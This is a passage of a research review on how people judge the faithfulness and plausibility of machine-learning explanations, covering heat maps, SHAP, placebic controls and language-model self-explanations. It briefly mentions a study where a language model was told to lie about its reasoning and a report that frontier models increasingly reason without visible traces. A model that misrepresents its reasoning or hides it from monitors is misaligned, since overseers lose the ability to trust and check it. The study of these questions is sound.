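In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) varied faithfulness separately from alignment, their term for how well an explanation agrees with what people know about the subject. The participants, 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, imagined advising a company or regulator on whether to adopt models that classify images. They classified each image themselves, then saw a heat map with a faithfulness score and chose one of five answers, from "reject the model" (−2) to "recommend the model" (+2). The researchers used this number as their measure of trust.

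The faithfulness score, or F-score, builds on the same idea as LIME:

$$F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z}\mathbb{1}\bigl[\,|f(z)-g(z)|<\delta\,\bigr]$$

In LIME's notation, this is the share of the $n$ altered copies of the image on which the model and its simple stand-in differ by less than a chosen amount $\delta$. The experiment used no models, however. The researchers made up the scores, either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95), and drew the heat maps by hand, highlighting either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant one. They told participants that each image came from a different model and that every model was 97% accurate.

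One of the three tasks was to tell male from female monarch butterflies. The researchers taught the students the difference but not the doctors, so the students were the experts. Another task was to tell monarchs from viceroys, another species, and the researchers taught both groups how. The third was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The researchers taught neither group, so the doctors were the experts because of their medical training. Because the students were the experts in one task and the doctors in another, the researchers could separate the effect of expertise from other differences between the groups.

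The table shows how much trust rose with aligned highlights and with a high F-score. Asterisks mark results that the paper treats as significant after correcting for 36 tests.

| Group | Aligned highlights, F-score high | Aligned highlights, F-score low | High F-score, highlights aligned | High F-score, highlights not aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly sex, laypeople (doctors) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80* |
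| Butterfly sex, experts (students) | 1.50* | 1.05* | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| X-rays, laypeople (students) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| X-rays, experts (doctors) | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness and experts base theirs on alignment. The evidence about experts is strong, because alignment raised their trust by about one to two points on a scale that spans four points. In the butterfly task where both groups were experts, both responded in the same way.

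The evidence about laypeople is weaker, since only one of their four responses to the F-score was significant. On X-rays, a high score beside aligned highlights raised the doctors' trust by 0.82 and the students' by 0.32. Although the doctors' result narrowly missed the corrected threshold (p = 0.0026, against 0.05/36 = 0.0014, which the paper misprints as 0.0001), they may have used the score too.

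Experts were sometimes right to consider alignment. If the F-score is 0.95 and the highlights are on the background, the model probably relies on the background, which is a good reason to reject it. With a score of 0.05, the highlights provide almost no information about the model, so their position should not matter. Yet even then, aligned highlights raised expert trust by 1.05 points for butterfly sex and 1.11 for X-rays. These gains were smaller than with a high score, so the experts may have partly discounted the unfaithful maps, but not nearly enough.

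The sample was small, and each combination of score and highlights appeared on only one image per task, so an unusual image could have affected the results. The paper also reports keeping only laypeople who misclassified all four images, which someone guessing would do one time in 16. But its averages are consistent with including all 22 students and 20 of the 22 doctors, so the actual exclusion rule must have been looser.

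The researchers gave participants a score for unfaithfulness and explained how to read it, so participants did not have to detect it themselves. One student relied on the score for the X-rays because they "didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct". A doctor called the heat maps "more important than any F value stats". Judges in an ordinary rating study see no such score and can rely only on their own knowledge.

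### Nonsense and well-made fictions

*Trust in automated decision making* (Papenmeier, 2019) tested whether people react to unfaithful explanations without a score. 327 people played a social media administrator using a classifier to find offensive tweets. The classifier was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate, and came with truthful explanations, nonsensical ones or none. With the 76% accurate classifier, people reported less trust and understanding when the explanations were nonsensical than when they were truthful. With the other two classifiers, the kind of explanation made no detectable difference.

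Nonsense explanations are implausible as well as unfaithful, so even the people who trusted them less may have noticed only that they made no sense. Similarly, *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that trust fell when a language model was told to lie about its reasoning, but such instructions may also make an explanation less convincing.

*Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. The researchers told 162 people that a machine learning system would help them label data. Participants judged whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. The supposed system chose its answers at random, and the researchers picked cases so that half the answers were wrong.

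One group saw only the answers, while the other also saw explanations that the researchers had built from similar cases in the data. For example, the explanation for one prediction of low stroke risk was that 86.36% of people with similar values were also at low risk. The figure was real, but it had not been used to make the prediction.

People who saw these explanations were more likely to agree with "I trust the system" (odds ratio 2.68, 95% confidence interval 1.36 to 5.31). If they had first disagreed with the system, they were more likely to switch to its answer (odds ratio 2.18, interval 1.04 to 4.56). They were also more confident in their final answers. The intervals are wide, so the effects could be slight or large, but stated trust and behaviour both changed in the wrong direction.

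No group in the experiment saw faithful explanations, which would have said that the system had guessed, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have preferred them. It does show that an explanation can raise a trust rating without containing any information about the model. The tasks were deliberately hard to check. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that people depend more on explanations when they cannot judge the answer for themselves, which would help explain why earlier studies of explanations and trust disagree.

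### Eight people and 9,600 ratings

Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, asked people to rate faithfulness directly. Eight participants each judged 100 cases of hate-speech classification by the transformer BERT. They saw each case in four forms:

- BERT's label alone
- an explanation written by a GPT language model
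- a GPT explanation written with knowledge of BERT's label
- a GPT explanation that also drew on SHAP scores for the words

They rated plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness from 1 to 5, which produced 9,600 ratings.

All three kinds of GPT explanation scored higher than the label alone on all three scales, by about half to two-thirds of a standard deviation. Participants trusted BERT's wrong classifications almost as much as its correct ones, with trust 96–98% as high. Ratings of faithfulness were almost unrelated to the thesis's measure of actual faithfulness (every correlation was below 0.03). Adding SHAP scores raised perceived faithfulness by about 0.17 points but did not help participants identify the faithful explanations.

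These results suggest that people gave text credit for being fluent. But the measure of "actual" faithfulness is seriously flawed because it relies on a dataset in which human annotators marked the words that justified each label, and BERT may not have used those words. It therefore measures what Han, Ektefaie and colleagues call alignment. The near-zero correlations show that the ratings did not follow the annotators' choices of words, but they don't show whether the ratings followed BERT's computation.

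The number of ratings also makes the study look larger than it is because, as with SelfExplain's judges, ratings from the same person are not independent. Even if all eight people rated GPT's explanations above the bare label, a sign test that counts each person once would give p = 0.008. The thesis reports p-values below 0.001, probably because its tests treat each person's ratings as independent.

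Even if all 800 ratings per condition were independent, the correlations would have a margin of error of about 0.07. That is enough to rule out a strong relationship among these eight people, but it gives little indication of how much other people would vary. The preference for some explanation over a bare label is believable, particularly because Sadeghi and colleagues found a similar effect on trust with 162 people. Supporting the claim that people cannot recognise faithfulness would require more raters and a measure based on what the classifier does.

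### Highlights made by people

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, compared machine explanations with ones that could not have come from the model. They used a question-answering task in which each answer is a short piece of a source text. Forty people answered questions and justified their answers by highlighting the text or writing an explanation. The researchers also produced heat maps for BERT's answers with Integrated Gradients and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the network to divide the output among the words.

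The human highlights averaged about 15 words, so the researchers showed only the 15 highest-scoring words from each machine map. This made the formats more alike, but the content still differed. Before this cut, the machine maps overlapped with the human highlights by only 22–24% when the person and the model were both right or both wrong.

Then 136 other people judged whether answers were correct. Each saw one kind of explanation, or none, for four right answers and four wrong ones, and believed everything came from an AI. People found the human highlights significantly more helpful than either kind of machine map; the gap with Integrated Gradients was 1.2 points out of 5. But those highlights showed what a person considered relevant and contained no information about BERT's computation. People found a control that highlighted only the answer about as helpful as the human highlights.

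The researchers suggest that people look for the words they would have highlighted themselves and approve of a map that matches. They call this explanation confirmation bias and say they noticed it in themselves when they checked the machine maps before the study.

Highlights that people found more helpful did not lead to better judgements. People judged 81% of answers correctly with Integrated Gradients, 79% with no highlights, and about 72% with LRP, human highlights or the answer alone. These differences were not significant, but with only 15 or 16 people per group, the study could have missed modest effects. Participants who found the explanations more helpful tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.26), as did those who trusted the AI more (−0.38).

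Pafla and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a good explanation helps people accept a right answer but may also persuade them to accept a wrong one. Participants accepted 95% of right answers but also 48% of wrong ones. The study does not prove that helpful explanations caused the mistakes. Half the answers were wrong, so anyone who trusted the AI completely would have scored 50%, and distrust was bound to improve scores. People might also have called an explanation helpful because they had already accepted the wrong answer it supported. And some of the wrong answers in the human condition were people's own mistakes, which may have been more or less convincing than BERT's.

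### Setting correctness at exact levels

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied faithfulness by degrees in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They generated wavy lines, each with a small peak or valley hidden among random ones of similar size. A simulated AI put lines with the peak in class A and lines with the valley in class B. A heat map marked the part of each line the AI had supposedly used. For some participants, the map completely covered the peak or valley. For others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. The maps looked equally convincing at every level, and participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge because the lines were meaningless.

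Each of the 200 participants saw maps at one level of correctness. They predicted the AI's class for 20 lines, learning the right answer after each, then predicted 20 more without feedback. Their accuracy averaged 69.0% with fully correct maps, 62.5% at 85% correctness, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than with fully correct maps, but the result at 85% was inconclusive.

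Participants' stated understanding also fell, but by less than their actual understanding. With fully correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With maps that were 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although that group had hardly done better than chance and only two of its 48 members could describe the real rule. People were therefore somewhat sensitive to bad explanations, at least after 20 rounds of feedback, which most rating studies don't provide.

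With fully correct maps, people who gave higher ratings also tended to predict better (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43). At lower levels of correctness, most correlations were close to zero. This analysis was exploratory, but if the result holds, ratings are informative mainly when the explanation is faithful. Researchers would then need to establish faithfulness by other means before relying on the ratings.

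The AI in this experiment was always right, so a correct map was accurate about both the AI and the task. The experiment therefore cannot show how people react to a faithful explanation of a model that uses a bad rule. Experts in the butterfly and X-ray study had good reason to reject such a model.

Prediction tests can expose an unfaithful explanation map that looks reasonable. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment that included a control map, which marked whatever stood out in a photograph, regardless of the classifier. People who studied these maps predicted the classifier's behaviour less accurately than people who saw no explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases its test for language models on the same idea, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model behaves on related inputs.

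### When plausibility is the goal

Readers do not always need a faithful explanation. Ehsan and colleagues knowingly gave up faithfulness for language that non-experts could follow. Pafla and colleagues' first goal was to show why an answer is correct. If a highlighted sentence contains the answer, the reader can check it there, regardless of how the model reached it. A faithful map that highlights scattered words may be useless for this purpose. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also treats the balance between faithfulness and plausibility as dependent on the application.

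*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses loans to illustrate how people need different explanations for different tasks. A rejected applicant who wants to know what to change may prefer a short list of the main factors to a complete account. An employee checking whether the model illegally used gender needs every detail to be accurate. In the paper's experiments, faithfulness was important for detecting forbidden information and for predicting the model's output. For predicting the effect of a changed input, having similar explanations for similar inputs mattered more than faithfulness.

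The defence of plausibility works best when readers check the explanation against something other than the model. Participants in the stroke, rain and water tasks had little to check against. Even when people can check, they may not. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants often spent little time on the explanations. Faithfulness alone would not protect readers from wrong answers either, because a model can be wrong and still report its reasoning faithfully, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

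The defence also suits some rating questions better than others. "Does this adequately justify the prediction?" can be a question about the quality of an argument, which readers may be able to judge from the text alone. The defence is less suited to "How much do you trust the model?", because that question is about something readers cannot see, and a well-made argument from another source can raise their ratings just as much.

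## Explanations written by language models compared with attribution methods

Language models can easily write fluent explanations, and researchers use them in two ways. Some have a language model describe an attribution chart for another model's prediction. Others have a language model make a prediction and then explain it in its own words. A description of a chart repeats any errors in the chart and can add new ones, but readers can check it against the chart. When a language model explains its own prediction, readers have nothing to check the explanation against.

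### Attribution charts with and without generated text

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven scenarios, each with a different chart. The charts included a LIME explanation of heart attack risk, SHAP scores for one patient's risk of death, and a heat map of a faulty circuit board. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol received an image of each chart and facts about the model being explained and its task, then wrote an explanation in six short parts. The text for the circuit board was about 200 words long.

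Each participant saw all seven charts twice, once with the text and once without, and the order of the two conditions was random. Each time, they rated their agreement with "I understand how the model works" and their trust in the prediction, both on five-point scales. Average stated understanding was 3.96 with the text and 3.61 without it, and average trust was 4.01 with the text and 3.76 without it. The estimated gains were 0.35 points for understanding (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.43) and 0.26 points for trust (0.18 to 0.33).

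The effect on ratings seems robust. The gains were about the same size among only the 75 participants who passed all the attention checks. An earlier run with 63 other people and text by an older model, GPT-4o, produced gains of 0.43 and 0.30.

It is less clear what in the text caused the gains. The researchers instructed the language model to present each chart as a decision support tool and to mention any improvements in accuracy. The circuit-board text therefore included an earlier study's finding that such heat maps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a reason to trust the system but doesn't describe the chart. Stated understanding rose most in this scenario, by 0.53 points, though people had also found this chart one of the hardest to understand without text.

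People spent only about 5% longer on the pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance. Either the text saved them time on the chart or many of them skimmed the text. People who rated the texts more helpful did not show larger gains in understanding or trust.

### What the mediation analysis shows

Truss and colleagues also examined whether the text increased trust *because* people felt they understood the model better. A mediation analysis splits the effect on trust into a part that goes through stated understanding and a remainder. The researchers averaged each participant's ratings over the seven scenarios, calculated how much the averages changed when the text was present, and fitted

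$$\Delta T_i=c'+b\,\Delta U_i+d\,(\bar U_i-\bar U)+e_i$$

Here $\Delta T_i$ and $\Delta U_i$ are the changes in participant $i$'s trust and stated understanding. The third term adjusts for how highly the participant rated understanding overall, and $e_i$ is the residual.

The estimate of $b$ was 0.682, so an extra point of stated understanding went with about two-thirds of a point of extra trust. Multiplying this by the average rise in stated understanding gives the indirect effect:

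$$0.351\times 0.682\approx 0.239$$

Trust rose by 0.255 in total. Stated understanding statistically accounts for all but 0.016 of that rise ($c'$).

This does not show that understanding caused the trust. The researchers varied the text but did not separately vary understanding. Someone who was impressed by the text might have given higher ratings for both, and the analysis would have attributed the extra trust to understanding. Trust could also have increased stated understanding. A rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that if the two ratings swapped roles in the analysis, trust would account for more than half of the rise in stated understanding. Naveed and colleagues found that people gave almost identical answers about understandability and trust, so it is a serious possibility that a general impression shaped both ratings here too.

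The analysis also cannot show that anyone understood the models better, because no question had a right answer. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have given people real understanding or only the illusion of it, and they recommend adding comprehension checks and error-detection tasks. They also didn't test whether trust rose more for good predictions than for bad ones.

### Generated text in tasks with right answers

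*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such texts help with tasks that have right answers, but used language models in place of human readers. The model to be explained forecast a household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks' use, the time of year and the number of public holidays. The language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the SHAP scores for 60 forecasts into plain-language texts of up to 200 words. In an earlier study, language models had rated texts from these two models 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

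GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were then told to act as readers with only a limited background in machine learning. They made 2,730 judgements in five experiments. In the comparisons below, they had the forecast, its inputs and the SHAP scores, with or without the text.

| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in an experiment with a placebic control | 45.0% | 47.9% |
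| Say how the forecast would change if the inputs changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks, with or without texts | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise forecasts from normal inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise forecasts from distorted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The text made no significant difference in the first four rows, but this is only weak evidence that the text is useless. In the task with changed inputs, the data are compatible with the odds of a correct answer being from about 20% lower to more than twice as high with the text than without it.

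The error-estimation tasks also had a problem. Readers had to put each forecast's error into one of four bands, and 29 of the 60 errors fell into the same band. Always choosing that band would have scored 48% in the first two experiments, at least as high as the language models scored with or without the text. A task that readers can hardly do is a poor test of whether an explanation helps. Lukassen and colleagues call the first of these tasks forward simulatability, but readers could see the model's output and only had to estimate its error. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, people had to predict the output.

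The last row shows the strongest result. The researchers gave the model implausibly low past consumption for cold weeks and implausibly high for warm ones, then produced new forecasts, SHAP scores and texts. Readers recognised half as many of these forecasts as unreliable when they had the text as when they did not (p < 0.001). Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the texts made the strange inputs seem reasonable by reporting the SHAP scores as if nothing were wrong. If so, a text can describe an attribution chart faithfully and still make a bad prediction more convincing. The experiment used only one kind of distortion, so other unusual inputs might give different results.

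The paper also concludes that the texts inflated confidence, but the results varied by experiment. In the first experiment, adding SHAP scores and figures on the model's past accuracy to the inputs raised readers' average confidence from 3.33 to 3.81 out of 5. Adding the text as well raised it to 3.92, but this further rise was not significant (p = 0.62). In the second experiment, the text raised confidence significantly, from 3.81 to 3.95 (p = 0.002). Confidence did not differ significantly in the task with changed inputs or the one with five earlier weeks.

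### Placebic controls

A reader may become more confident because of what an explanation contains, or just because one is given. Placebic controls are meant to separate these effects. The term goes back to a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept uninformative excuses for small inconveniences.

As a control, Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the texts so that each forecast came with a text about a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 without text, 3.90 with the wrong text and 3.95 with the right text. They conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, not its content. But the difference between the wrong text and no text narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), so the study did not establish that any text is enough to raise confidence. The difference between the right and wrong texts was not significant either (p = 0.12),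 but confidence rose only about two-thirds as much with the wrong text as with the right one, so the content may have contributed.

A text about another week also contains information. Some of its figures contradict the SHAP scores shown beside it, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch. *Beyond Satisfaction* puts misleading explanations in a separate category and considers them generally unsuitable as a baseline. Its placebic explanations were true but told people nothing new.

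That study tested 189 people, who had to choose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start claiming their state pension to receive the most money over their lifetimes. They practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each one. A third got no explanation, a third got placebic ones, and a third got actionable ones. For a single person with a long life expectancy, the placebic explanation was only that claiming at 70 pays the most in the long run. The actionable one was that people who expect to live long should wait because waiting increases their monthly payments.

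Participants then did ten more cases without explanations.

| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.05 years |
| Actionable | 2.52 years |

People who had received actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had received placebic ones (p = 0.0025). Their errors were also smaller than those of people without explanations, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.073). They did earn significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than people without explanations.

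Satisfaction with the AI agent was nearly the same for both kinds of explanation. A test for equivalence indicated that the averages differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048). This is stronger evidence of similarity than the null result in the earlier study of chess puzzles, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*.

Participants also rated whether the explanations had helped them understand the cases. These ratings were higher for the actionable explanations, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.091), and the equivalence test was inconclusive. People who made smaller errors also gave higher ratings (a correlation of −0.32 with error), while satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (−0.07). Asking whether an explanation helped may therefore be more informative than asking whether people enjoyed the agent. But participants saw their errors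 after each test case, so those who had done well may have given the explanations some of the credit.

Neither study found that placebic explanations satisfied people significantly more than no explanation. Evidence on trust is also mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes an experiment in which placebic explanations raised trust in a recommender system as much as real ones did. In another, they raised trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. The effect of fluent but empty text on trust probably depends on the setting, so researchers need to include a placebic condition. Truss and colleagues did not include one, so their results cannot show how much of the extra trust any well-written text would have produced.

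### Language models as stand-ins for people

Using language models as readers is quick and lets researchers repeat a task thousands of times, but the results may not apply to people. Results also differed between the two models that Lukassen and colleagues used. With the SHAP scores and past accuracy but no text, DeepSeek-R1 had an estimated 52% chance of choosing the right error band for a typical week, while GPT-4o had a 16% chance. A study that used only one of them could have reached a very different conclusion about how hard the task was.

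The researchers had each model judge texts written by both models, so that neither judged only its own writing. They acknowledge that their findings are not direct evidence about human thinking. They suggest that people may be even more easily swayed by fluent text, but their experiments do not test this.

In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) studied quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's parameters with less numerical precision. Forty-eight native English speakers rated how trustworthy and coherent the models' explanations of their own answers were. Language models then rated the same explanations, so the study could compare them directly with human judges.

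The language models generally agreed with one another, especially on coherence, but their agreement with people was weak or negative, and never statistically significant. Wang and colleagues suspect that the language models judged surface features such as fluency and length. The explanations differed only slightly in quality, so agreement might be better where the differences are larger. The models and people also gave ratings rather than doing tasks with right answers, so the results do not directly test the method that Lukassen and colleagues used. But they show that several language models can agree with one another when people do not agree with them.

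### Comparing a model's own explanation with heat maps

Researchers call a language model's account of its own answer a self-explanation. This explanation may have played no part in producing the answer, whereas a concept bottleneck model's prediction depends on the concepts it displays as its explanation.

In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) had four language models explain their answers by selecting words from the input, which made the explanations easier to compare with heat maps. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, looked for signs of forced labour in news articles, and checked claims about climate change against Wikipedia passages. When a model answered correctly for a review or news article, it then had to pick out the words that supported its answer.

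The researchers compared these words with words that people had marked, using Cohen's kappa. This measure corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of words on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose a person and a model each mark three words in a ten-word review, and two of the words they mark are the same. They agree on eight words, the two that both marked and the six that neither marked. Chance alone would give 58% agreement, so kappa is 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52.

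English film reviews were again the easiest case, with kappa mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 on the forced-labour articles and from 0.12 to 0.24 on the climate claims. The low figures partly reflect disagreement among people, since the annotators of the climate claims had an average kappa of only 0.36 with one another.

Agreement with people measures plausibility. To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked words in the reviews and forced-labour articles and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer weakened. They compared words from the self-explanations with words people had marked and words scored highly by two attribution methods, a form of gradient saliency and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Pafla and colleagues had also used LRP.

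Masking the words from self-explanations generally caused the steepest early fall, even compared with LRP. But the comparison with attribution methods was uneven. The self-explanations didn't rank their words, so the researchers tested the words and masked those with the largest effect first. For LRP, they used the method's own ranking. The fall was less pronounced when they masked the self-explanation's words in random order, so some of the apparent advantage over LRP came from the sorting.

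The comparison with human annotations was fairer because the researchers sorted the annotators' words in the same way. Self-explanations did at least as well overall. But the annotators' words also weakened the model's answer, although the annotators knew nothing about the model. A language model could therefore do well on this test by recognising good evidence in the text, without knowing how it reached its answer.

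LRP often gave high scores to formatting, such as the special marker at the start of the input, and to names of news agencies, dates and web addresses. People would probably rate these as poor justifications, but the scores might still describe the model accurately, since it needs the formatting to process its input. If a classifier relied on the name of a news agency, that would be useful to know, as it was for Ribeiro and colleagues to learn that their classifier relied on "Posting". A self-explanation that picks out only sensible evidence could hide such a problem.

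### Comparing self-explanations with SHAP scores

Other researchers use SHAP as the standard for judging a self-explanation. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested four small language models on predicting company bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences. The models received a list of facts about each case, such as a borrower's income, and gave a probability. The researchers calculated SHAP scores for 250 cases per task, which took about 440 runs of the model for each loan application.

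In separate prompts, they named one feature at a time and asked the models whether its impact on the classification task would be positive, negative or neutral. They then compared the answers with the SHAP scores. They counted a feature's impact as positive if its scores tended to rise with its value (a correlation above 0.1), negative if the correlation was below −0.1, and neutral if it was in between. Guessing would give 33% agreement.

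| Model | Agreement with SHAP | Agreement when also asked for a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

These are averages over the three tasks, which had only 47 features in total. Even if the features were independent, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. Gemma clearly did better than guessing, while Mistral and Qwen did not.

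*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at two features in loan applications. Three language models answered that a higher ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely. The SHAP scores of two models matched this answer, but in Gemma a high ratio tended to *raise* the predicted chance of repayment. For the other feature, the lender's credit grade, all three models' answers matched their SHAP scores.

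A contradiction like Gemma's is a good reason to investigate a model, but agreement with SHAP is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

- The prompts were about the classification task, not the model's own predictions. A language model could correctly answer that debt makes repayment less likely and still use debt differently when it estimates a probability.
- A correlation can misrepresent how a model uses a feature. If both very low and very high values raise the predicted risk, the correlation may be near zero and the feature will count as neutral, although it matters a great deal. A feature with tiny SHAP scores will count as positive if those scores rise steadily with its value.
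- The SHAP scores were estimates. The researchers filled in missing features from five typical cases and used only four random orders of the features per case. Different choices could change the scores, especially for models whose predictions were weak. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models in the three-task study averaged between 0.53 and 0.64.
- SHAP measures how the output depends on the input, not the steps in between. A self-explanation could describe one of those steps correctly and have no counterpart in the SHAP scores.

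A model's explanation can also agree with its SHAP scores when the model has no insight into itself. Debt generally makes repayment less likely, so a model that uses debt sensibly and answers from general knowledge will match its scores. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models in the three-task study inferred their answers from the feature names. They propose replacing the names with neutral labels, as Jalali and colleagues did in their study of house prices.

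### Testing self-explanations by changing the input

A more direct test is to ask a model for a change to the text that would alter its answer, then check whether it does. In their quantization study, Wang and colleagues had six language models slightly edit a text to change their own prediction, then ran each edited text through the same model. The uncompressed models' edits changed the prediction in 61% to 67% of cases on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but in only 29% to 49% of cases on news articles. These models were often wrong about what would change their own answers. This test needs no SHAP scores, but a model could also fail it because it is bad at editing text.

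The 48 human judges generally rated explanations from uncompressed models as more trustworthy and coherent than those from quantized ones, by up to 8.5%. Measured faithfulness also fell slightly on average with quantization, by 1.5% for edited texts and up to 3.9% for written explanations. The lower ratings may reflect less coherent text, which people can see for themselves, rather than the loss of faithfulness, because the judges had no information about how the models reached their answers. The study compared versions of the same models, so it does not show whether people would prefer a self-explanation to a heat map.

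Faithfulness measures can also give conflicting results. Wang and colleagues tested written explanations with two measures. The first, a bias test, adds something to the prompt that biases the model towards an answer, and counts an explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the bias. The second, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to compare which input words influenced the answer and which influenced the explanation, and a higher score means a more faithful explanation. For one 14-billion-parameter model, a form of quantization cut the share of explanations that passed the bias test from 90.0% to 41.8%, but raised the CC-SHAP score from 0.82 to 0.90. Whether quantization seemed to make the explanations less faithful therefore depended on the measure.

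The written explanations in that study were the step-by-step reasoning that the models produced before answering. Even faithful reasoning of this kind can explain only the part of the work that a model writes down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

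## What else differs when a self-explaining model is compared with a post-hoc method

A judge who prefers a self-explaining model's phrases to a heat map may like their wording, number or layout, or the model behind them, regardless of how the phrases were produced. The table shows what differed in five of the experiments. The first three compared self-explaining models with post-hoc methods. The last two did not, but they show how to vary the explanation while keeping the model the same.

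| Study | Same model for every method? | What people saw | True labels shown? | Items | Measures | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajagopal and colleagues | Unclear | Phrases from the review and the training data, against a word heat map and a training sentence | Yes, for two of the three questions | 50 review sentences, probably nearly all classified correctly | Justification, understandability, trust; a small prediction test without rivals | SelfExplain |
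| Hase and Bansal | No, but similar accuracy | Word weights, a rule, a series of edits, a prototype, or all four | Yes, beside the examples people studied | Equal numbers of right and wrong predictions | Predicting the output; ratings | None overall |
| Kim and colleagues | No | Heat maps or prototypes, each with its own interface | No, except in one repeat | Right and wrong predictions | Accepting predictions; choosing among four | GradCAM for choosing, ProtoPNet for rejecting wrong predictions |
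| Bogani and colleagues | Yes | A label, with or without six concepts | No | Eight right and two wrong predictions per person | Accuracy, confidence, trust | No clear winner among the three kinds of support |
| Truss and colleagues | Yes, within each scenario | A chart, with or without generated text | Not part of the task | Seven fixed scenarios | Stated understanding and trust | Chart with text |

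### Errors that these differences can cause

If the methods explain different models, ratings may reflect differences between the models rather than the explanations. A more accurate model may get higher ratings because explanations of wrong predictions can look worse, but this effect is probably small. In Hase and Bansal's study, explanations of right predictions scored higher than explanations of wrong ones by 0.32 points on reviews and 0.45 on income data, on a seven-point scale. With gaps of that size, a model that is right five percentage points more often would gain only about 0.02 points in its average rating. The gap may be larger when judges see the true label, as they did in SelfExplain's study, but even a two-point gap would raise that model's average by only 0.1 points.

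Equally accurate models can also rely on different words, and judges may mark down a faithful heat map because the model it explains relies on poor evidence. Hase and Bansal limited this problem by giving their prototype model the same structure as the ordinary network up to the last layer. For the Composite method, they copied the ordinary network's trained layers unchanged.

SelfExplain's judges compared its phrases with single words and whole sentences, so they may have preferred its explanations simply because they were phrases. Rajagopal and colleagues could have tested this by including ACD or SOC, post-hoc methods that also score phrases. If judges had liked ACD's phrases just as much, their preference would have been for phrases in general rather than SelfExplain's in particular.

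A method that shows two kinds of explanation is more likely to show something people find convincing than a method that shows one, even if the extra material doesn't help them understand the model. If each kind has a 50% chance of containing something convincing, and the chances are independent, showing both raises the chance to 75%. Hase and Bansal's Composite explanations received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve people's predictions of the model's behavior.

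When each method has its own interface, it is hard to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the interface's design. Kim and colleagues tried to present every method as favourably as they could, which for ProtoTree meant hiding most of the tree. A different simplification might have changed how the methods ranked. Researchers also have to choose what to hold equal across groups. Hase and Bansal gave every group the same number of explained examples and let people read at their own pace, but they note that researchers could equalise reading time or computing time instead. Equal numbers of examples favour long explanations, because people can spend longer on them, while equal reading time favours short ones.

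Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns against showing explanations only for the correct category. In her example, a photograph of a dog produces essentially the same heat map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the husky map would think the network had good reasons for its answer.

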